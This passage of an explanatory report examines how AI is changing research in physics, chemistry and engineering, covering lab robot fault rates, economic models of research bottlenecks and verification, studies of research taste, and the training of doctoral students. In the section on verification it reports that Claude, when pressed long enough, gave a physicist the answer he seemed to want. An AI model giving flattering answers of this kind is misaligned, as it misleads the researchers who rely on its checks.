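The A-Lab runs through the night without anyone in the room. According to Sisson, when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out and the robots can't recover, a sleeping graduate student gets an email and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

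The corrected supplement gives measured failure rates. The A-Lab processed 2,455 samples over 18 months, and on average about 3.9% of operations had faults. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of the faults. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples, or roughly 12. The fault rate generally fell over time as the team learned what could go wrong and programmed the system to deal with it.

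A fault stops the affected task until a person intervenes, but the other stations keep working. The supplement doesn't specify whether the 3.9% fault rate is per sample or per task. At 21 samples a day, with five tasks each, that would mean a stoppage almost every day if the rate is per sample, or about four a day if it is per task. Most faults can be fixed by following prepared instructions, but a few require somebody to work out a new solution.

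People also do routine work that these figures leave out. They load vials, crucibles and bottles of powder, refill the ingredients and clean the sample holders. Sisson reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher and that its staff improve the machines, set the direction of research and decide what to test.

Researchers are trying to automate some of the supervision too. Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) presents a system that checks a robot's work with a camera, because most laboratory robots continue after a mistake without detecting it. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an AI system called AutoLabs turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot and checks them for errors. Rock-Torcivia reports in *Inside AutoLabs* (2026) that an expert must still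 supervise it.

Larger laboratories will need more of this work unless their machines become more reliable. The Chinese university is building a nine-storey facility for more than 500 robots and over 10,000 experiments a day. It hasn't reported a fault rate, but one fault in every 100 experiments would leave its staff with 100 faults a day to fix.

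## Which research skills gain and lose value

The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Who posed the problem | Who solved it | Who checked it | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-parameter calculation | Schwartz | Claude, under Schwartz's direction | Schwartz, with help from GPT and Gemini | Other physicists use the paper and are comparing it with data |
| Fifty unpublished problems | Specialists in each field | AI agents, the best of which solved 49 | The organisers, using the specialists' answers, some of which needed correcting | At least one physicist now has AI check old papers daily |
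| Jamming identity | Parisi, Zamponi and three colleagues | Claude | Parisi and Zamponi | A firmer link between two theories, but no new numbers |
| Navier–Stokes blowup | Fefferman, for the Clay Institute | About 10,000 OpenAI agents, using two mathematicians' strategy | A computer, through a formal proof in Lean | Almost nothing for engineers |
| AlphaEvolve at Google | Google's engineers | AlphaEvolve | Automatic evaluators, then engineers | Google recovered 0.7% of its computing resources |
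| Chemistry at Molecule.one | Scientists set a broad task, and language models proposed experiments | Language models, robots and chemists | Chemists, who repeated 14 reactions by hand in the first project | Two new methods that other laboratories can try |
| A-Lab | The A-Lab's team, from a database of predictions | Software and robots | Software, then outside chemists, then the team by hand | A corrected paper with 36 confirmed successes instead of 41 |

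People set the task in all seven cases, AI did most of the solving, and people usually made the final check. The practical benefit had little to do with how famous the problem was. Selection partly explains this pattern, since people gave AI the problems that suited it and publicised the attempts that worked. Economists have built models of research to work out what happens as AI takes over more of the steps.

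### Better search and the value of judgement

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat research as a search through an enormous number of combinations, such as the ingredients and conditions for a reaction. AI helps by predicting which ones are worth testing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate catalysts work. A laboratory that tests them in random order needs about 91 tests, on average, to find the first. If an AI system ranks the candidates and puts five of the working ones in its top 50, the laboratory needs about nine tests.

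The model divides research into four stages. In the first Molecule.one project, the question was how to improve a common reaction, the idea was to add an oxidant, the design was a particular recipe with TEMPO, and the test was a screen of thousands of tiny reactions. The growth of knowledge is then

α × β × γ × δ × (existing knowledge) × (number of scientists),

where the four Greek letters stand for productivity in questions, ideas, designs and tests.

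Because the stages multiply, a tenfold improvement in design makes research ten times as productive if nothing else changes. It also makes good judgement more valuable, so in this model judgement complements AI. Someone who improves the choice of questions by 20% adds 0.2 units of output when the laboratory produces one unit, and two units when it produces ten.

That conclusion depends on Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that people will still have to supply judgement for the next ten years or so. They define judgement as the ability to assess what actual and possible states of the world mean, in practice and in terms of values. Their reason is that judgement matters most where data are sparse and AI has little to learn from. They don't derive the assumption from their model, and they accept that AI may eventually acquire human-level judgement. They also expect larger gains where more scientists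 are expert users of AI, which would make that expertise, like judgement, a complement to AI.

### Why the tasks AI can't do matter so much

A model that multiplies the stages together allows unlimited progress from improving just one of them. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes stronger bottlenecks. In his model, a laboratory with a fixed budget has to complete many tasks, and doing one extremely well only partly makes up for doing another badly. People can do every task, while AI can do some, and the laboratory uses AI for a task only if it gets more done per dollar than people would.

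Three quantities determine how much AI helps. They are the share of tasks it does (*g*), its cost advantage at those tasks (*c*) and the strength of the bottlenecks (*k*, between 0 and 1). If *c* is 100, a dollar spent on AI buys 100 times as much as a dollar spent on people. Compared with a laboratory where people do everything, one can write Jones's main result as

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *g*) + *g*/*c*^*k*)^(1/*k*).

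When *k* is 1, this becomes Amdahl's law, the formula for the 100-day project. A smaller *k* means weaker bottlenecks.

| Share of tasks AI does | AI's cost advantage | Speed-up with strict bottlenecks (*k* = 1) | Speed-up with weaker bottlenecks (*k* = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 10,000 times | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 100 times | 9.2 | 27.7 |

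If an AI system is already 100 times cheaper than people at half the tasks, extending it to 90% of the tasks matters far more than making it 10,000 times cheaper at the same half. This is one reason near-perfect scores on set calculations are such weak evidence of how fast physics as a whole advances.

The model also predicts how a laboratory divides its budget between AI and people. In the case with weaker bottlenecks, if AI does half the tasks at the same cost as people, the laboratory spends half its budget on people. If AI becomes 100 times cheaper, that share rises to 91%, because people's tasks are now the bottleneck. The skills used in those tasks complement AI. But if AI then learns to do 90% of all the tasks, people's share falls to 53%, all of it for the remaining tenth of the work. A skill therefore gains value while AI improves at other tasks, and loses value once AI can do the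 same work more cheaply.

Jones takes wages as given, so his model predicts how a laboratory divides its spending, not what a physicist will earn. He also assumes, for simplicity, that people are equally productive at every task. A theorist who has spent 20 years on integrals can't easily move to an optics bench, so individual researchers could lose work even while their laboratory spends more on people.

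The bottlenecks also differ between fields. In the lecture slides *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) writes that AI can design and test software thousands of times on a computer, while drugs and chips need physical tests. Tomašev and colleagues likewise expect fields that can check results by computer to advance faster. They point out that testing a new theory in high-energy physics can require time at a facility such as the Large Hadron Collider, which many other researchers also want to use.

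### A thousand hours of expert checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that verification will be the scarce input. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the output can fall. This opens a gap between what AI can produce and what people can afford to check. The model covers the whole economy, but it fits research well because scientists can't safely build on a result that nobody has checked.

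Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hours of expert time for checking results, and each result takes 10 hours to check. It can certify at most 100 results, whether AI proposes 200 or 200,000. Halving the checking time would double that limit.

Now suppose AI does most of the checking, and an expert spends one hour on each result to confirm that it answers the right question. The laboratory can then certify 1,000 results. Say 20% of the original proposals contain a mistake that the expert wouldn't notice in an hour, and the AI checker passes every correct proposal. If the checker catches 90% of the mistakes, about 24 of the 1,000 certified results are wrong. If it catches only half, about 111 are wrong.

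The laboratory can't tell from the AI's own reports which of these is happening. It could spend 500 hours fully checking 50 randomly chosen results, and would expect to find about one mistake in the better case and five or six in the worse. The remaining 500 hours would be enough to certify 500 results, still five times as many as without AI. Part of the expert's work would then be to measure how reliable the AI checker is.

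Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI that produced the result, which creates false confidence. Schwartz had this problem when Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same term. He also found that Claude tended to stop after finding one error, so he had to keep asking it to check until it found nothing new. But if he pressed it long enough, it would give him the answer he seemed to want.

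That was in December 2025, and by autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra was correcting experts' solutions. Human checking remains valuable as long as it catches mistakes that AI misses, but for some calculations AI may already be better at finding them.

### Does research taste stay human?

Many scientists expect that research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, will remain a human skill. Agents still propose dull problems, so Chandra and colleagues suggest that physicists, long told to "shut up and calculate", may now need to "stop and think". They also admit that physicists are far from agreeing on which problems are interesting, which makes taste hard to test.

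Schwartz wrote in early 2026 that language models are profoundly creative but can't sense which paths might be fruitful before trying them. He called this missing ability "taste", but he doesn't expect models to lack it for long. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that one of Schwartz's slides at a careers session for young physicists that March read, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." According to Huxiu, by the autumn he was predicting that AI would do most of the creative steps by itself by the summer of 2027. His observations are evidence about the models he used, and his forecast contradicts the claim that taste will remain a human skill.

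#### A figure of 71% from economics

In *The Ideation Bottleneck*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of AI's weakness lies in its ideas by comparing 912 economics papers written entirely by AI with 41 human-written papers from two leading journals. Two language models, trained on past publication decisions, rated a short summary of each paper's idea. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, graded how well each paper carried out its idea.

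The human papers did better on both ideas, by 2.23 standard deviations, and execution, by 0.90. Li added the two gaps and calculated that ideas account for 71% of the total (2.23/3.13). Only seven AI papers beat the median human paper on both measures.

The 71% figure is weaker evidence than its precision suggests. Editors at leading journals had already selected the human papers, partly for their ideas, while the AI papers included everything the system had produced. The models that rated the ideas had learned from the prestige of the journals where earlier work appeared, so they may favour the kind of work that prestigious journals publish. Li also notes that the models had learned mainly from management research.

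The system that wrote the AI papers searched for policy changes, and 74% of its papers used the same method, which compares people who were affected by a change with people who weren't. The system's design may therefore explain some of the weakness in the papers' ideas. When another AI judge ranked whole papers in a tournament, its ranking matched the execution scores more closely than the idea scores.

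#### Choosing experiments in AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found an AI model that was better than human experts at one part of research taste. It tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill had little effect on the result.

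Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts used the same coding agent but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip.

Compared with the best expert attempt at each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but it is entirely above 1. An average run with Opus cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

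The tasks suited AI in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and every experiment received a quick and reliable score. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had also worked with the scores visible, so the 0.54 figure probably understates how well the model compares with them.

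The experts were also better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the models' labelled submissions or the experts' submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, so the test provides little evidence about which of them would have more original ideas.

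#### Choosing what to investigate

Models' judgement looks less impressive when they have more freedom. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose and rank small experiments. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. AI auditors judged 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 5% of the experiments opened a new direction.

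The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks did. But Kanke found no evidence that a model's top choice was better than the experiment it had written down first. A laboratory that could run only one of the five experiments would therefore gain little from the ranking. All the judges were AI models, so their judgments of which experiments are valuable may differ from a researcher's.

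Human experts also sometimes disagree with each other. For a benchmark called TASTE, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to choose between the two research proposals in each pair. It kept 92 pairs and estimates that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time. According to Kanke, AI judges agree with the experts on this benchmark little more often than they would by chance.

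*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of AI's ideas, but it mostly covers sciences other than physics, chemistry and engineering. Bao and colleagues gave 26 language models the puzzles behind scientists' recent papers and asked those scientists to rate the resulting hypotheses. Of 6,749 participants, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Biology provided 68% of the papers, medicine 20%, social science 9% and chemistry 3%. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, the main preprint site for physics, partly because the models had probably learned from its papers.

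Each model rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, but in 90.6% of those cases none of the models did. Predictions of no effect matter because they can show where a theory stops working. AI judges, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek from 2025, also rated almost every idea as fairly good, while scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The correlation between AI and scientist ratings never exceeded 0.35.

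The audit also raises doubts about human taste. Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, and plausibility influenced them more than novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue AI's hypotheses even when they rated them just as highly. Bao and colleagues trained a small language model on the ratings, and its predictions agreed with scientists' preferences more closely than reviewers agreed with one another. AI can therefore learn what scientists like, but that isn't the same as predicting which ideas will prove important.

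AI can already choose efficient experiments when somebody has set the goal and the metric, at least in AI research, but its proposals are weaker when it has to find the goal itself. These studies therefore support a narrower claim than "taste stays human". None of them tested whether physicists, chemists or engineers choose better problems than current AI, so the evidence for those fields is still mostly what experts say they have seen.

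### The Toner-Rodgers study

One study seemed to provide the missing measurement in materials science. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about 1,018 scientists at a large American company. It reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers covered it widely.

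In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT did not publish its review, but the paper can no longer support any claim about AI in research.

The paper's most influential claims, which were about judgement, are as unreliable as its figures for discoveries and patents. It reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at recognising which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing. It also reported that AI took on 57% of the work of generating ideas and that scientists moved to evaluating candidates instead. Both claims fit the models of Agrawal and Jones, and either could still be true. But the paper has been disowned and cannot be trusted, so it is not evidence for those models or for the view that expert judgement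 complements AI.

### More papers, and what is known about jobs

The number of papers submitted to arXiv's high-energy theory section is a cruder but more reliable measure. Huxiu reports that researchers submitted about 30% more from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The largest annual rise in the previous 20 years was 8%. AI is the most likely explanation, since prominent physicists, including Edward Witten and Juan Maldacena, have acknowledged its help in recent papers. But the count doesn't show which papers involved AI.

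The 30% rise in papers also doesn't show that physicists are learning 30% more about nature. Schwartz told an interviewer that many of the papers are poorly written but that the science is probably quite solid. Nobody can be sure, because nobody can read them all. As in the example with 1,000 hours of checking, if the total time physicists spend reading stays the same, 30% more papers leaves 23% less time for each one.

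There is much less evidence about employment and pay. Suvrat Raju, who helped organise the fifty-problem test, has paused admitting doctoral students until he can see what they would face. Some physics students earn $80 to $100 an hour writing problems that companies use to train AI, but Andreas Karch points out that this work isn't a career and doesn't provide health insurance. These examples show that some people are changing their plans, but not whether universities and companies employ fewer physicists. They also don't cover chemists or engineers.

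### The skills, ranked by strength of evidence

The table describes how demand for each kind of work changes if AI keeps roughly its present strengths. It starts with the skills for which the evidence is strongest.

| Skill | Likely change in value | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Falls | Strong: repeated tests and completed research |
| Coding | Falls for routine work | Strong: agents did most of it in several cases |
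| Verification | Rises for now | Fairly strong: experts caught serious errors, but AI now catches some of theirs |
| Experimental handwork | Rises for repairs and unusual tasks, falls for repetitive ones | Moderate: detailed records from a few laboratories |
| Modelling | Rises for now | Moderate: agents do much worse on whole projects than on set problems |
| Problem choice | Probably rises, but perhaps not for long | Weak and mixed: little measurement outside AI research |
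| Responsibility | Rises | Weak: mostly rules and arguments |

**Calculation.** Huxiu reports that Emre Onur Kahya of Istanbul Technical University says Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours. The original took him a year and 500 pages of work by hand. Calculation skills will still be useful for checking AI's work, since Schwartz could find a bad formula only because he knew how to derive the right one. That makes it harder to decide how much calculation new researchers should learn.

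**Coding.** Abhijit Chakraborty, a postdoctoral researcher at Virginia Tech, told APS News (2026) that AI can reduce a four- or five-hour coding task to a conversation of 10 to 15 minutes. This is one person's estimate for one kind of task. Schwartz still writes some code, but by early 2026 he hadn't compiled a program by hand for months. Specifying what a program should do remains harder to delegate to AI, as AlphaEvolve's users found when they had to keep rewriting their objectives.

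The value of verification skills depends on the kind of check. AI is good at rechecking algebraic derivations and may soon do this more reliably than most experts. It is weaker at noticing that a check is circular, or that an X-ray pattern fits a familiar compound just as well as the predicted one. A researcher who can design an independent test is therefore better protected from automation than one who mainly looks for slips.

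Schwartz advises students to consider experimental fields. He describes physicists reaching into a cramped vacuum chamber to tighten a flange by feel, or moving a mirror by a fraction of a millimetre to align a laser. Robots with the necessary sense of touch are difficult and expensive to build. But robots already do the repetitive mixing at Molecule.one, so being physical doesn't protect work from automation. At the A-Lab, people still do the irregular repairs.

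**Modelling.** Correct mathematics can give a wrong result if it starts from a poor simplification, as it did for the wing near the stall. Agents did much worse on whole research projects than on set problems, partly because they had to choose the simplifications themselves.

**Problem choice.** Karch told an interviewer that physicists with a big idea now have to keep quiet about it, because anyone who hears it can set an agent to work on it. This suggests that good ideas have become more valuable relative to the work of carrying them out, but that the person who has the idea may find it harder to benefit. Jimenez and colleagues expect people to keep the job of creating new ways to think about a field, while AI explores the possibilities within existing knowledge. The experiments on taste haven't tested this prediction.

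**Responsibility.** Schwartz wanted to name Claude as a co-author, but arXiv doesn't allow it because, it says, a language model can't take responsibility. So he accepted full responsibility for the paper. Catalini and colleagues expect more of the income in an automated economy to go to whoever can insure an outcome as well as produce it. An engineer who signs off on a wing provides something similar to that insurance. Laws, journals and customers create the demand for the signature, so it could last even if AI became better at checking, or disappear if their requirements changed.

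## How new researchers learn when AI does the starter projects

Schwartz found the bad formula in Claude's draft because he had spent decades deriving similar ones. Physicists usually start learning that skill in graduate school, on small, safe projects of the kind AI can now finish in hours. If students stop doing those projects, fewer people may be able to tell when an AI system's answer is wrong in 20 years.

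### What students and supervisors got from each other

At Harvard, according to Schwartz, theory students mostly take classes in their first year and begin research in their second. Their first projects usually follow up earlier studies, with an established method and a clear goal, so they almost always succeed. Students learn the techniques and make mistakes that their supervisor can easily spot. From the third year, they work on open-ended problems, where they choose a direction, decide which approximations matter, and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong.

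Many of the fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics were adapted from published calculations. Chandra and colleagues say supervisors often give new students this kind of exercise. The student has to survey the literature and master the method, and may end up with a first original result.

Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay by the astrophysicist Minas Karamanis, describes a new professor who gives a doctoral student a project that the professor could finish in a month or two but expects to take the student about a year. One imaginary student misreads a sign convention and spends two weeks looking for a factor of two. The professor gets a paper in return for weekly meetings, and the student learns to see that a plot is wrong before checking it.

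In chemistry and materials science, much of the routine work is physical. Students learn what a bad sample looks like as they weigh powders, load instruments and repeat failed reactions. Robots at Molecule.one and the A-Lab now do much of the repetitive work.

The student acquires what economists call tacit knowledge, practical skill that people can't fully write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) cites evidence that people learn it faster near someone who has it. At one large company, young software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

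### When the student's work stops paying for the training

Suppose a supervisor could do a starter project alone in 240 hours, or supervise a student through it in 100 hours. Suppose also that AI makes the supervisor ten times faster, as Schwartz estimated for himself.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's time to do the project without a student | 240 hours | 24 hours |
| Supervisor's time to guide a student through it | 100 hours | 100 hours |
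| Time the supervisor saves by taking the student | 140 hours | −76 hours |

The student in this example is as able as before and learns as much, but the supervisor now gives up 76 hours to train them, whereas training a student used to save the supervisor 140 hours. Chandra and colleagues conclude that such problems are no longer appropriate for beginners unless everyone understands that the aim is to work through the problem rather than to get the answer.

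The supervisor might recover the loss later, when the student can do work that AI can't. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this longer exchange. The trainee in the model has no money to pay for training and can't make a binding promise to pay later, so the trainee works in exchange for being taught. With AI, a trainee has to know more than before to be of any use, but AI can also help a fully trained person get more done.

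In the model, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Suppose AI alone produces 100 units of work a week and a trained person using it produces 400. The ratio is about 4, so the guarantee holds. If AI improves to 200 units and the trained person to 450, the ratio falls to about 2.25 and the guarantee no longer holds.

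A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. The senior keeps everything the trainee produces until training ends, and so wants to teach slowly. But the trainee can leave at any time and earn from what they already know. If people discount future income at a rate *r* per year, full output starting in *T* years is worth e^(−*rT*) times as much as full output starting now. A trainee who can already produce more than that share of full output gains by leaving at once, so to keep a trainee for *T* years, the senior must at first teach them no more than they need to produce that share. A longer apprenticeship therefore gives the senior more years of work, but from a less capable trainee. The best length for the senior is *T* = 1/*r*, and the trainee's output then grows by a factor of *e* during training.

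With a discount rate of 20% a year, training lasts five years and the trainee starts at 1/*e*, or 37%, of full output. If AI alone can produce 25% of a trained person's output, the training stays the same. If AI can produce 80%, a trainee who can produce only 37% can't add to what AI already does. The trainee then has to start at 80%, and the apprenticeship shrinks to ln(1.25)/0.2, or about 1.1 years, because the senior has little left to teach in exchange for work.

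The model fits engineering firms better than physics departments. A firm has to recover the cost of training before a rival hires the trainee away. Garicano discusses this problem in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. His example is law firms, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. In a university, a grant often pays the student, and a good supervisor doesn't hold back knowledge to keep a student longer. But Karamanis points out that departments need papers to justify their funding, so professors also feel some pressure to produce them the cheaper way.

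Ide's model shows that training can get worse even if every student still finds a place. For example, 60 students might use a research method that needs six per group, so the ten best supervisors take them all. If AI does part of the routine work and each group needs only four students, five more supervisors can run groups, and total output rises. But 20 students now learn from the supervisors ranked 11th to 15th, and will later pass on what they learned. The students would gladly pay for a place with the best supervisors, but they can't borrow the money because banks won't lend against a skill they can't verify or repossess.

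The effect reverses if AI saves the best supervisors enough time for each to run two projects, with four students on each. The top ten can then take 80 students. Schwartz already runs four or five projects at once, but he gives the tasks to Claude. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, because young workers have done relatively badly in the occupations most exposed to it. That evidence comes from the wider labour market, and it doesn't yet show whom those workers learned from.

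### What people learn when AI helps

These models assume that people learn by working. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) tested how AI help affects that learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had to complete two short programming tasks with Trio. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that saw their code and would write a correct solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

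The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). People without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

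Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write or debug most of their code averaged below 40%. Those who asked it to explain things, or asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more. But Shen and Tamkin didn't assign these habits at random, and only a few people had each one. The participants who scored higher may have been stronger programmers to begin with.

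A trial with physics students had the opposite result. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports on 194 Harvard undergraduates over two lessons. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and the other in a class built around group problem-solving, which usually works better than a lecture. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes compared with 60 minutes in class.

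The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's trial would do the whole task if asked, while the Harvard tutor revealed instructor-written solutions one step at a time and was instructed not to give away the full answer. The trials suggest that AI can teach well when it leaves the work to the learner, and that people learn less when it does the work for them. Most tools that doctoral students use for research are built to finish the task.

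The result from programmers probably applies in part to doctoral students, because much of a starter project in theoretical physics or engineering is writing code and finding out why it gives the wrong number. Debugging is also close to the skill Schwartz needed to check Claude's work. But the experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, while a doctoral student has years to fill a gap and a supervisor who may notice it. The loss could also grow if a student who never learned to debug depends on AI more with each project. Neither trial followed people long enough to tell whether the loss shrinks or grows, and neither measured whether they became better at choosing problems or judging results.

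### The case for reaching harder problems sooner

Matt von Hippel agrees with Karamanis that the main product of a student project is the trained student. But in 4gravitons' *What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren’t* (2026), he raises the objection that not all suffering is educational. In the 1700s, Leonhard Euler calculated certain numbers by hand, digit after digit. Nobody asks students to do that now, and they still seem to turn out all right. More recently, computer algebra took over students' drudge work without replacing the students.

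Karamanis answers that nobody can tell in advance which drudgery will be useful. A student may realise only three years later, while working on a different problem, that a particular afternoon of debugging taught them something fundamental. This is a good reason for caution, but taken literally, it would also have justified making students keep calculating digits by hand, as Euler did. Over the centuries, teachers have dropped many exercises by guessing which ones mattered. They had decades to correct their guesses about computer algebra, but AI took only nine months to go from failing Schwartz's one-prompt test to doing a nine-loop calculation.

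The blog post *The Physics Professor Who Won't Touch AI* (2026) makes a bolder case, criticising senior physicists for treating as sacred the idea that students must understand physics first, by which they mean being able to derive things. It compares these physicists to revolutionaries who put theory before practice, and argues for acting first and adjusting later. It supports this with a historical analogy but gives no record of what students have achieved this way.

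Some evidence suggests that beginners can now get further. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the people who got new mathematical results by prompting AI agents had no formal mathematical expertise. An untrained person can therefore obtain a result, at least where a computer can check the proof, but this doesn't show that the person could have found a mistake or could choose the next problem. Being able to find mistakes matters more in physics, where a wrong formula can still produce a convincing plot.

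Schwartz says he never gets stuck any more and is constantly learning. He uses the time he saves to try ambitious problems, though most of these attempts fail. But he already knew the physics. Karamanis likewise finds that people in his research group use AI agents well because they trained first and can explain every modelling choice. No trial has yet given one group of doctoral students AI from the start, made another wait, and compared them several years later.

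Karamanis imagines that comparison with two students, Alice and Bob. Each publishes one solid paper in their first year, but Bob's AI agent read the papers, fixed the code and wrote the text. A hiring committee can't tell them apart, but without the agent Bob is still a beginner. The story is persuasive about the first year, when a student's results are a poor measure of what they know. It is less convincing about the next twenty years, because Karamanis assumes that stronger models will still need a supervisor who knows what the answer should look like. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra was finding errors in experts' solutions. If that continues, Bob may have less need for Alice's skill in checking calculations, though he would still need to know which calculation to ask for.

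### What supervisors and departments are trying

The starkest change is that Suvrat Raju has paused taking new doctoral students. He told Kagan-Kans that after seeing the results he slept badly for a couple of nights, out of astonishment, excitement and fear. The pause keeps students from starting a career that may disappear, but it will leave a gap in training if the career survives.

Huxiu describes calculation as a rite of passage that built physicists' intuition, and reports that doctoral students are anxious about their prospects now that AI does the calculations. In March, Schwartz spoke at a careers session that drew a crowd of young physicists at a meeting of the American Physical Society (APS). Physics World reports that they came for practical advice and got something more philosophical. These reports describe a mood and don't include figures on how many students have changed their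 plans.

Physicists have long selected students by their ability to solve set problems, through olympiads, entrance tests and doctoral qualifying exams. Chandra and colleagues list all three as signs of how much the field values this skill. These exams still show whether students understand the material, if they take them without AI. Open-ended projects are a better test of whether someone can find a good problem. A published paper has become weaker evidence of ability, because applicants like Bob can have one too.

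**Exercises without AI.** Under the condition set by Chandra and colleagues, a starter project becomes more like a long homework problem. The student works through a calculation that AI could do, and the supervisor doesn't need the result. Karamanis thinks outright bans on AI are unenforceable, and unfair when professors use the same tools in private. A better test, which he suggests in passing, is whether a researcher can explain to a colleague, from first principles, why the third term in an expansion has the sign it does. A supervisor can ask for this explanation without knowing which tools the student used.

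The physicist David Shih teaches his students and postdoctoral researchers to guide AI systems such as Claude and check their output, according to Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks universities may need formal courses in this way of working. Schwartz's project would make good teaching material because its errors are known. Teachers could give students the polished draft from the third day and ask them to find the bad formula. But Schwartz needed hours to find it, so beginners would probably have to derive some simpler formulas by hand first.

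Students who follow Schwartz's advice to consider experimental fields will meet AI there too. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) describes a project that will use AI to help control Mu2e, a Fermilab experiment that looks for a very rare change of one particle into another. The AI will help choose settings such as the strength of the magnetic fields. Students learn this kind of tuning by doing it. Sarah Demers, who works on Mu2e and chairs Yale's physics department, says tuning such machines can feel more like an art than a science, and she calls AI's help with it a godsend.

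Demers, who has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT, is leading work on an APS policy statement about AI. At MIT, *3 Questions* (Koperniak, 2026) presents an essay by Sasha Rakhlin on what departments in mathematics, statistics, machine learning and engineering need to decide. Teachers there have rebuilt an undergraduate software class around language models. One of them wrote in a memo for MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, that students will use AI anyway, so the question is how, and "as yet, I have no answer".

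If a student's routine work no longer covers the cost of supervision, someone else has to pay for it directly. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) discusses government grants and loans, and agreements in which trainees accept lower pay for a period after they finish. Rayo prefers that universities teach broad principles, so that graduates start above the level of AI. That would help engineering firms, but a university that trains its own researchers would still have to pay for the training. According to Garicano, Singapore already refunds firms up to 90% of wage costs when they provide certified training in judgement. A research funder could similarly pay for the supervisor's 76 hours without expecting a paper in return.

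## What researchers and AI companies each contribute and keep

An AI company can set terms every time somebody uses its model, so it could ask for a share of whatever the user finds, whereas a university has no claim on what its graduates discover later. OpenAI's executives discussed asking for such a share in 2026, although the company's standard contracts gave customers everything the models produced for them.

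Three kinds of firm take part in this research. Model companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general AI models and sell access to them. Laboratory-platform companies own the equipment for testing ideas and the software that runs it. Molecule.one, for example, licenses Maria to drug companies, contract manufacturers and model companies. Industrial users, such as drug makers and chipmakers, supply the problems and use the answers.

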